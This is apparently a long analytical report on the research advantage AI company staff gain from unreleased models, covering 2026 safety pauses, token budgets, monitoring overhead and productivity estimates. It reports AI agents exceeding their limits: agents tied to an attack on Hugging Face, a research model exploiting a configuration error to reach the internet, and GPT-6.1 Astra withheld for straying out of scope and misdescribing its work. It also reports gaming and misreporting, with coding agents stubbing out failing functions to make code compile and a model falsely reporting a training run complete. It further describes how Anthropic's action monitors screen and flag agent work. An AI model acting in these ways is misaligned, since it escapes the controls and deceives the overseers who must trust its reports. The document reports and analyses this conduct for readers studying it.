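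On 7 August, the company paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, so research on making models more capable presumably waited longer.

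OpenAI also changed how staff got access to the model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that an Astra model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted deployment before more staff can use it as a coding agent. The card gives no dates for these steps. A later product page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says only that OpenAI rolled the model out internally "weeks before launch".

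These statements allow a rough estimate of the release gap. OpenAI introduced the restricted period in response to the July incident and the Critical finding, so broad use of Astra as a coding agent probably began in August. That would make the gap about two to four weeks, plus up to a week for the rollout to customers. Astra is older than that, since OpenAI paused some of its training after the July incident. Counting from that training would add weeks in which few employees, if any, could use the model for their own work.

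OpenAI gives two examples of what staff did with Astra. The company's developer and marketing teams used it to turn three hours of footage into a promotional video. Engineers used it to find a memory problem that was slowing down Codex in a test environment. Their fix cut the waiting time per turn by a factor of 25 but raised peak memory use by about 30%. The second example is closer to AI research, since OpenAI's researchers use Codex. But OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol could have found the same problem, or whether the fix made any difference outside the test environment.

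The release began on 3 September. Semafor reported that Astra was at first limited to businesses, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that access would follow over the coming week for paid ChatGPT users and through the API, the service developers use to build on a model. Only a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, got the most advanced hacking capabilities. For most purposes, the release was general within about a week, and the remaining restriction matters much less for AI research than Fable 5's restriction on building language models.

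A spokesperson told Forlini that the release was late by "a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and because OpenAI then took extra time over safety. While training is on hold, nobody gets a better model, but extra testing of a finished model can give staff more time with it before the public gets access, if they are allowed to use it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

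OpenAI had expected to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported on 29 September that the company had abandoned the plan after internal tests. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

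OpenAI held back only the Astra version of GPT-6.1, because of how it behaved. Cyber capability alone would not have stopped the release. GPT-6.1 Sol was already on sale, and in late October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold, to paying customers.

Customers got GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the reports of the cancellation. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it scores 5.2% higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. It is also the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, though an unreleased model could have reached that level earlier.

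It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is GPT-6.1 Astra with more training or a separate model. If OpenAI trained the same base further, the cancellation wasted little of the original work.

If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good as its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, and staff used it freely from late September, they would have had a model of that quality seven weeks before customers did. Both assumptions are doubtful, because OpenAI had nearly two more months to improve GPT-6.2 Astra, and the public accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra describe tests rather than daily work.

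The faults that stopped the release would also have made the model less useful for research. An agent that goes beyond its instructions might change training code that nobody asked it to touch. If it then describes its work badly, a researcher has to check everything. It might still save time on small tasks, but staff couldn't safely let it run a long experiment unsupervised.

OpenAI now separates research, where it tests models in isolated environments, from internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. A model that fails on alignment could therefore stay in research, where staff can study it but not use it as an everyday assistant. OpenAI doesn't say whether this happened to GPT-6.1 Astra.

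Much of employees' daily work may not need an unreleased model. InfoCity reports that OpenAI employees use GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, as their default. Sol is less than 0.5% behind Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost. However, the claim about employees may come from a misreading of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which calls Sol "our go-to model for everyday work". That phrase could be a recommendation to customers.

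### Research time lost to the pauses

The pauses differed in length and in what they stopped.

| Pause at OpenAI | Length | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and tool use, from July | Limited service back "fairly quickly", the rest case by case | Frontier models in research clusters running code or using tools that could reach the internet | Runs without such access |
| Reinforcement learning, after the July incident | Two weeks | Training of the latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | Work outside this category, apart from the other pauses |
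| Largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August, at most 39 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents | The largest planned frontier run | Smaller training runs and evaluations, after the two-week pause |
| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August, with many workloads still stopped on 18 August | Astra activities without the new protections | Astra training and evaluations that had them |
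| Frontier training and use, September | 11 days, until 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal running of frontier models | Security tests by teams of AI agents |

The September pause, which began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, affected staff most directly. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October. Inference means running a model, so for 11 days employees lost at least some of their use of the best models, including any that customers didn't have. Outsiders learned of the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

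The two-week pause and the September pause add up to 25 of the 73 days between 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and 1 October, or about a third. The share of research lost could have been smaller, because reinforcement learning is only one stage of building a model and researchers could still analyse old results, prepare data or plan new experiments. It could also have been larger, because the later restrictions continued between the two pauses and engineers had to rebuild security instead of doing other work. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total.

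The hold on the largest run may have delayed the model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof by up to 39 days. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August and counts that model's training from the same date, so this was probably the run that produced it. The model began producing major results within days of that date.

Monitoring can continue to slow work after a pause ends. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing as the model use being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, 100 hours of computing would leave about 83 for the work itself. This overhead varies between tasks and applies only to work that OpenAI monitors. Monitoring can also interrupt work. Under the system OpenAI described in August, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes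 that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI has also stopped giving models live internet access during frontier training. Models learning to browse use stored copies of web pages instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until its safeguards improve. It considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluations, so the restriction probably slows research less than the pauses did.

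Anthropic has lost time too. A spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security work. The spokesperson did not name the model or say how long the delay lasted. Delaying pretraining pushes back every later stage, including when staff first get the model.

### Longer waits and smaller head starts

A safety delay increases the head start only if staff can use the better model while others wait. This was nearly the case with Mythos Preview, which customers waited 105 days for. At OpenAI, much of the delay came before or during staff use, so counting the days until release would overstate what staff gained.

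Even a short pause may outweigh a long period of early access when the model speeds up research only modestly. Suppose, with purely illustrative percentages, that an unreleased model makes research 10% faster than the best public one, and staff have it for seven weeks before customers get one as good. Staff gain about five days of research. If a pause then stops half of the company's research for 11 days, the company loses five and a half days. If the model doubled research speed, the time lost to the same pause would be much less than the time gained.

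A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, even if its customers also wait longer. If all the leading companies pause for about the same length of time, their relative positions change little, although the next models arrive later.

Safety limits applied more to internal use in 2026 because the incidents had happened before release. After the Hugging Face attack, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that external deployment was "no longer the important barrier for harm", as quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. In his view, a capable model with bad aims could already do damage during training or internal tests. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

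The limits also restrict AI research more than mathematics. The Navier–Stokes agents could work in isolation, but much AI research requires a model to run code, and running code was one of the first things OpenAI paused after the July incident.

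## What staff get that customers do not: usage limits, context, speed and safeguards

Early access ends when customers get the same model, but staff keep an advantage if they can use it on better terms. They might have larger budgets, faster answers, longer context, fewer safeguards, access to internal systems, or permission to let agents work with less checking. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others, and customers with enough money can buy several of them.

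| Term of use | Best example among staff | What customers had at about the same time | Importance for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Half of OpenAI's researchers each used over $600 of tokens a day in August 2026 | The same tokens at list price | High for universities and small companies, low for rivals |
| Speed | OpenAI ran a test on a faster version of its API | Faster service for an extra charge | Moderate |
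| Context length | No published figure for the Bun project | Up to 1 million tokens with Claude Fable 5 | Probably low |
| Safeguards | OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails in July 2026 | The guarded version, with looser limits for some verified users | High only where a safeguard covers AI development |
| Internal code and clusters | Agents find faults in OpenAI's research systems | Agents working on the customer's own systems | High for most outsiders, low for rivals |
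| Human checking | People at Anthropic review about 50 flagged cases a week | Customers choose how closely to check their own agents | Unclear |

### Token budgets and the scale of internal use

Anthropic's employees don't have to pay for their tokens, as Willison (2026) points out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 of tokens a day at customer prices, and a tenth were using more than $7,000. At those rates, 250 working days of use would cost more than $150,000 per person at the median and more than $1.75 million for each person in the top tenth. OpenAI counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It doesn't report their usage limits.

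An outside group could buy the same amount, but ten academics would need $1.5 million a year to match the usage of OpenAI's median researcher. Rival companies can give their staff their own models instead. A generous budget is therefore a large advantage over universities and a small one, if any, over Google or Anthropic.

Use of coding agents inside OpenAI grew quickly in 2026. In January, the median researcher used them only modestly, and until June the agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports similar growth in token counts, with median use in the research department 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

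The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of that model's general release on 9 July. It states that "the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference grew 100-fold" over the previous six months. Transformer's version of the claim omits the word "research", which makes it sound like a share of all OpenAI's computing. The share must have started at 1% or less, because it can't exceed 100%. If it started at 0.1%, for example, coding agents used only 10% of research computing in July.

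Internal token use by agents rose about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI doesn't explain why the share of computing rose so much faster. Newer models may need more computing per token, or use by researchers may have grown faster than use by other departments. OpenAI says neither figure alone measures research progress.

OpenAI reports that while it was testing GPT-5.6 internally, active researchers each generated an average of more than twice as many output tokens a day as at the peak for GPT-5.5. Staff evidently used the new model heavily before customers could buy it. But use was rising fast anyway, so the better model may account for only part of the increase.

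About 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That figure doesn't separate agents running on unreleased models from those running on models customers already had, so it is better evidence of a large budget than of early access.

### Speed and context length

In a footnote to its GPT-5.6 announcement, OpenAI says it ran one hacking test on its "alpha API", which produces answers faster than the public one, and then adjusted the times to match what customers would get. Some runs that had finished within the time limit exceeded it after the adjustment. OpenAI doesn't say how much faster the alpha API is or whether researchers use it for everyday work.

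Customers could also pay for more speed, through priority processing in the API or a fast mode in Codex. OpenAI had promised to serve GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second from July, at first only to selected customers, according to a passage quoted in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, a discussion thread that minimaxir started. At that speed, a model writes 30,000 tokens in 40 seconds, compared with ten minutes at an illustrative 50 tokens per second.

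Speed helps most when each step depends on the one before, as in tracking down a fault in a training run. If the work splits into independent parts, running more copies of a slower model does nearly as well.

Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Claude Fable 5 accepts up to 1 million tokens, according to the newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. That is about 1,500 pages by the conversion OpenAI used for GPT-4. Staff would probably gain little from a longer limit, because models use very long inputs less reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on GraphWalks, one of OpenAI's long-context tests, fell from 90.7% with 256,000 tokens to 77.1% with 1 million. Engineers can also divide a large job among many agents, each with its own context, and keep shared decisions in a file that all the agents read.

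### Safeguards

On 9 July 2026, customers got GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards that, by OpenAI's estimate, blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on earlier models. Two days later, a version without guardrails was used in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Transformer explains that researchers often use such "helpful-only" versions in these evaluations because a refusal would hide what the model can do. Verified customers could apply for looser limits on defensive security work, but OpenAI still blocked some of their requests.

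Most AI researchers rarely need help with hacking, so this difference does little to speed up their work. Safeguards can matter more in other sciences. For example, OpenAI left Anthropic's Fable 5 out of its comparison on a genomics test because the model refused most of the questions.

For AI research, the most important safeguard is Fable 5's restriction on building frontier language models. It is the clearest case of staff having better terms after a release, since customers can't remove it by paying more. But customers can switch to another company's model. GPT-5.6 Sol came out 30 days after Fable 5 and scored 58.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, compared with 59.9 for Fable 5. OpenAI's announcement describes safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and promotes the model for AI research. Anthropic's restriction therefore probably held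 outsiders back most during those 30 days.

### Internal systems and human checking

Staff can connect a model to the company's training code, experiment records and computing clusters. OpenAI's researchers report that agents are particularly good at finding faults in its research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels.

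A customer can connect the same model to its own code, but a university, unlike a rival AI company, has no frontier training system for an agent to repair. This may be the largest difference between staff and most outside researchers, and it would remain even if every model were released on the day staff got it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators working inside the company access comparable to its employees'. That would help them examine the company's work but wouldn't give their own institutions a frontier cluster.

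Agents at Anthropic work with little direct human supervision of their individual actions. Mint reports that an automated monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out. In August, the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Other software checks those again and passes about 50 to people.

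These figures concern safety monitoring, and staff still check the quality of the work in other ways. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Customers can also decide how much freedom to give an agent on their own systems, so it isn't clear that staff have an advantage here. OpenAI's staff had less freedom after the Hugging Face attack.

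### The port of Bun to Rust

The most detailed public account of one employee's work with an unreleased model and a very large token budget is Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and that Claude Code depends on. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes how he translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, mostly with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

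Bun had been crashing and leaking memory. In Zig, programmers must write code to free memory that the program no longer needs, and it is easy to forget to free it or to free it twice. Rust frees memory automatically in most cases, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

The port took 11 days, from 3 to 14 May 2026. Sumner started 37 days before Fable 5's general release and merged the new code into Bun 26 days before it. He used about 50 workflows in Claude Code, each of which distributed a stream of tasks among a group of agents. At the peak, he ran four workflows at once, with 16 agents each.

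1. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Agents then traced how long each part of the program needed its memory and recorded the answers in a shared file.
2. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections.
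3. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They got the program to start, then fixed failing tests until Bun's whole test suite passed on six platforms.

Agents working in the same folder ran version-control commands that disrupted one another's work, so Sumner banned those commands. When he asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones. He changed the reviewers' instructions, telling them to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and corrected the workflows rather than the code.

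The main check on the result was the tests, which were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked for both versions of Bun. They made more than a million checks on each of three operating systems, and Sumner confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests. The reviewing agents saw the proposed changes without the writing agent's reasoning, which made them less likely to accept its assumptions. Sumner also compared much of the old and new code himself, but he couldn't have closely checked all of the million added lines in that time.

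The port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one case, the Zig code performed a necessary step inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. Zig ran that step in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent left it out of the released version. As a result, a feature that refreshes web pages during development failed in some cases in the released version, though it worked in the version for developers.

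The 11 days also exclude a good deal of work done after the merge. Sumner's team completed 11 rounds of automated security review and addressed the findings. By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the Rust version was available for testing but not yet as a regular release of Bun, although Claude Code had been using it since 17 June.

Up to the merge, the project used about $165,000 of tokens at API prices, or $15,000 a day. That daily figure is about twice the threshold for the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code well a year. He writes that his team would never have spent that year on it, so the port was an extra project that became worth doing, and it didn't save three years of labour that Anthropic would otherwise have paid for.

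A customer who wanted to attempt the same port that week could have used Claude Opus 4.7, which had been on sale since 16 April. On Anthropic's compiler-writing test, which is fairly similar work, Opus 4.7 scored about 15 percentage points below Mythos 5, the less restricted form of Fable 5. Opus 4.7 might have managed much of the port, but with more mistakes and supervision. Nobody has published the same port done with both models, so Sumner's result can't show how much the unreleased model added.

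The customer would also have needed software to coordinate the agents. Sumner says he would have had to write his own without Claude Code's workflows, but he does not say whether customers had those workflows in early May. Money would have been less of an obstacle for a large company. Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 4.8, so if Opus 4.7 cost the same as Opus 4.8, the same number of tokens would have cost about $82,000 on Opus 4.7. The project averaged about 370,000 new input tokens and 44,000 output tokens a minute. An individual subscription would probably not allow that rate, but a large business could plausibly negotiate it.

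The direct benefit to AI research was small. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner reports that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. The project was also unusually well suited to agents, because the old program defined the right behaviour and the tests could detect most errors. A researcher with a new training method, by contrast, usually has no working version to compare it with.

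### Competition for chips

Tokens that are free to an employee still cost the company something, because a chip that runs the employee's agents can't serve a customer or train a model at the same time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using computing equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI divided its computing roughly equally between research and serving users over that year.

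The cost of Sumner's port therefore depends on how Anthropic would otherwise have used the chips. If they would have been idle, Anthropic paid for little more than electricity. If they would have served paying customers, it lost up to $165,000 in revenue. If they would have run experiments, the port slowed research elsewhere in the company.

OpenAI seems to reassign freed chips quickly. After it restricted GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, the computing power that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Use by other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Those chips were running training and experiments, not staff agents, but the shift suggests that OpenAI has few chips to spare.

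So far, agents don't seem to have crowded out experiments at OpenAI. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, even as agents took a larger share of research computing. OpenAI's total computing had grown significantly since 2025, which may be why it could increase both. But the share given to coding agents can't keep rising at the rate of early 2026. If it was 10% in July, a tenfold increase would leave no research computing for training runs. After that, staff use could grow only with more chips, models that need less computing, or computing that now serves customers.

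## How much faster research goes with an unreleased model

No company has published a measurement of how much faster its research goes with an unreleased model than with the best public one. Anthropic has asked its staff how much AI helps compared with no AI, so one has to estimate the value of early access from the difference between two such answers, one for the unreleased model and one for the best public model.

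### What staff report

For its system card on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees how much more productive the model made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% (2.52 times as productive) and a median of 100%. If only one person answered 700%, that answer alone raised the mean from about 115% to 152%.

Dario Amodei gave a much lower figure in a podcast interview the same month. He guessed that coding models provided a total speed-up of 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He was probably thinking of the company's overall progress, while the employees were rating their own work.

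Anthropic reports a fourfold gain for Mythos Preview. According to METR, the figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. Their answers varied widely, and the system card doesn't give the wording of the question. The figure is a geometric mean, which gives a few very high answers less influence than an ordinary average does. People who have just received a better model may think first of the tasks it has sped up, and notice only later that the slow tasks now take up most of their time.

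METR ran a more careful survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. More than a third were academics or doctoral students, and most respondents presumably could use only public models. METR asked mainly about the value of their work rather than its speed. For example, it asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

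The median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, while the median gain in speed was 3 times. When METR asked the same question about different dates, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

These answers may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they had in mind its early 2025 experiment, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

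### Four meanings of uplift

"Four times as productive" can mean several things. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, separates four of them:

- **Serial labour acceleration:** how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are now.
- **Parallel labour acceleration:** how many times as many equally skilled people, also without AI, the company would need.
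- **Current work acceleration:** how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- **Share of work done by AI:** for example, the percentage of code that a model wrote.

A fourfold serial acceleration is worth more than a fourfold parallel one, because four people can't usually finish a chain of dependent steps four times as fast as one person. The share of work done by AI is even harder to convert into a speedup. Redwood Research has guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has little value.

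Current work acceleration, which compares how long the same tasks would take with and without AI, is misleading because people take on different tasks when they have AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The rest of the week's work goes no faster. Without AI, the same tasks would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the researcher could truthfully report working nearly four times as fast. But without AI the researcher would not have built the website, and the research would have gone about as well. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys may be making this comparison.

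Greenblatt guesses that Mythos Preview gives a serial labour acceleration of about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He has low confidence in both numbers and doesn't derive them from data. He believes Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x. METR's results for the value of work are in the same range.

A large gain on some tasks becomes a small gain overall because the other tasks still take as long as before. Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and a model makes it four times as fast. The week's work then takes 60% + 10% = 70% of a week, so the researcher is only 1.43 times as fast. Over time, a company can improve on this by moving people to the steps that are still slow, but only if those people have the skills.

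Many of those steps require judgement, which was one of Mythos Preview's weaknesses. Employees told Anthropic that it was worse than an entry-level colleague at managing week-long tasks with unclear goals, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work. In one session, a user asked it for a tutorial on adapting software for a different kind of chip. The user found four factual errors, asked the model twice to check its facts, and then found more. The model had also reported that a training run was complete after mistaking the target for the progress so far. Having the model write a draft in minutes saves much less time if an expert then has to check every line.

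Greenblatt writes that a true fourfold serial acceleration would move his median estimate for AI that can automate coding from about four years away to 1.3 years away. Most of that change would come from learning that models were already closer to full automation than he had thought.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Staff who work faster still have to wait for experiments. Redwood Research's post converts serial labour acceleration into a speed-up of AI progress as follows.

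1. If staff worked *X* times as fast and had *X* times as much computing for experiments, research would go *X* times as fast.
2. Research speed is therefore roughly *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is the labour acceleration and *C* is the increase in computing for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, as the first step requires, but the split between them is Greenblatt's judgement.
3. A better model gives the company no extra chips, so *C* stays at 1 and research speed is *L*^0.55. With *L* = 4, research goes about 2.15 times as fast.
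4. About two thirds of AI progress comes from research and one third from larger training runs, which faster staff don't enlarge. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × *L*^0.55 + 1/3.

A fourfold labour acceleration makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the normal pace of progress would take a labour acceleration (*L*) of about 5.3x, at which *L*^0.55 reaches 2.5. The formula ignores that new ideas get harder to find, so it describes the pace at one moment and not over several years.

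Greenblatt also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, and the choice makes a big difference.

| Exponent for labour | Progress with 4x labour acceleration | Progress with 1.55x | Labour acceleration needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34x | 1.09x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.76x | 1.18x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.09x | 1.24x | 3.7x |

In a formula of this type, a company that divides its budget efficiently spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. That would suggest an exponent for labour nearer to 0.3 than to 0.55, though the estimate may not cover all research spending. The paper also reports that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing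 in AI research was inconclusive.

Research may account for less than two thirds of progress, too. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates for the full process of building a model, which imply that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3.5 to 10 each year. The total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If training runs grow at the same rate, research accounts for between half and two thirds of progress. If its share is half, and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 is right, labour would have to speed up about 7.4x to double the pace of progress. This is close to the 8x that Greenblatt attributes to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model.

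Anthropic claims that doubling its rate of progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed, or roughly 40x. Greenblatt is very sceptical. By his formula, a 40x uplift would make progress more than five times as fast, although he trusts the formula only up to about 30x. To match Anthropic's claim, the exponent for labour would have to be about 0.25, which is lower than any he considers plausible.

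Anthropic may think that computing power limits research much more than Greenblatt thinks it does, but it hasn't published its calculation. It may also think the poll is only loosely related to real productivity. In that case, 40x is a prediction about future poll answers and can't go into the formula.

### The advantage over the best public model

Without early access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff would have used Opus 4.6. The rough arithmetic below uses the figures above to estimate the difference between the two.

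If staff worked 4 times as fast with Mythos Preview and 2.52 times as fast with Opus 4.6, then by Greenblatt's formula overall progress would be 1.76 and 1.44 times as fast, respectively. Progress with Mythos Preview would then be 1.22 times as fast as with Opus 4.6. Over the 15 weeks between first staff use of Mythos Preview and the release of a public model of its class, Anthropic would have made about three weeks' more progress than with Opus 4.6.

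The lower estimates give a much smaller gain. Greenblatt estimates 1.55x for Mythos Preview. He has put the slightly older Opus 4.5 at about 1.3x, so 1.35x is a reasonable assumption for Opus 4.6. With these figures, progress is only about 5.5% faster, and Anthropic gains less than a week.

| Exponent for labour | Extra progress in 15 weeks, 4x against 2.52x | Extra progress in 15 weeks, 1.55x against 1.35x |
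|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 weeks | 3 days |
| 0.55 | 3.3 weeks | 6 days |
| 0.7 | 4.5 weeks | 8 days |

As a separate check, the value of AI reported in METR's survey rose from 1.3x to 2x between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 13% every 15 weeks if the growth was steady. People who always had models 15 weeks ahead of the public would be at 2x when everyone else was at about 1.77x. By the same formula, that difference makes progress about 5% faster, which is again a gain of less than a week. The agreement is encouraging, but both calculations rely on people's guesses about their own work.

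The three-week figure could be too low or too high. It compares a geometric mean from 130 people with an ordinary mean from 16. Using the median for Opus 4.6, which was 2x, would raise the gain to about five weeks. But the advantage shrank before the 15 weeks were over, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 after 51 days. If Opus 4.7 halved the advantage, the gain would fall from about 23 days to 17. The advantage did not disappear, since the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic (2026) published on 28 May, still ranks Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model.

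Evidence from OpenAI is less direct. Willison discusses a chart of agent spending in which the median researcher's use rose from about $150 of tokens a day in July 2026 to about $600 in late August. His best guess is that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. That guess is doubtful because OpenAI was restricting work on Astra in August. Even if he is right, a fourfold rise in spending doesn't mean that research went four times as fast.

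OpenAI's 11-day pause in September, when employees lost some of their access to frontier models, was somewhat like an experiment because OpenAI could compare how much its researchers achieved before, during and after it. But OpenAI also paused some training at the same time, which would make the effect of losing access harder to isolate. It has not published such a comparison.

### Changes of lead as a test

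If early access greatly sped up research, the company with the best internal model should pull away from the others. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, but no model has led for long since. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and early July 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

That count is of models, so it can include a company overtaking its own earlier model. In a table from Epoch AI that runs to December 2025, 12 models took the lead after GPT-4, but the lead passed to another company only seven times. OpenAI held it from September 2024 to November 2025, except for a week or two when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead. The changes of lead are therefore weaker evidence against a lasting advantage than they seem from the count of 17.

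OpenAI's long run in the lead began with o1, so knowing how to train reasoning models could explain it just as well as early access could. OpenAI also wasn't far ahead. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it scored 150.0, and the best model from another company, xAI's Grok 4, scored 147.4. That difference is about two months of progress at the usual pace. Google took the lead three months after GPT-5's release.

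The index is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from early access. An extra three weeks of progress adds less than one point, while the margin of error on a single model's score often spans several points. Rivals also have unreleased models, so if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gain three weeks from early access, all three move faster without gaining on one another.

A better comparison is with companies that have no in-house model as good as the leaders'. DeepSeek's R1 was about three points behind the best public model when it came out in January 2025. In December, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's table was almost nine points behind. A growing advantage from early access would widen the gap, but so would American limits on chip exports, and the score for that Chinese model is especially uncertain. The Chinese developers also have their own models in-house before release,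 but this gives them little advantage if a better model is already on sale.

Across the whole field, Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, three of four capability measures show strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. But the acceleration began before most researchers used coding agents, so AI assistance probably did not cause it.

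The best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. If AI companies' staff gained as much as METR's respondents between March 2025 and March 2026, Greenblatt's formula implies that the pace should have risen by nearly 20% in that year, to between 16 and 17 points. Harder problems may have cancelled out the gain, or it may be too small to see yet. Todd similarly judged in spring 2026 that AI researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

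Epoch AI found that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. Public models also improved a great deal over that year, so early access may account for little of the increase.

### Whether the gains compound

A gain of three weeks matters more if it also brings forward later models. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition has three links:

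- how much extra research effort improves algorithms, allowing for ideas that get harder to find;
- how much a more capable model adds to research effort;
- how much better algorithms raise the capability of the next model.

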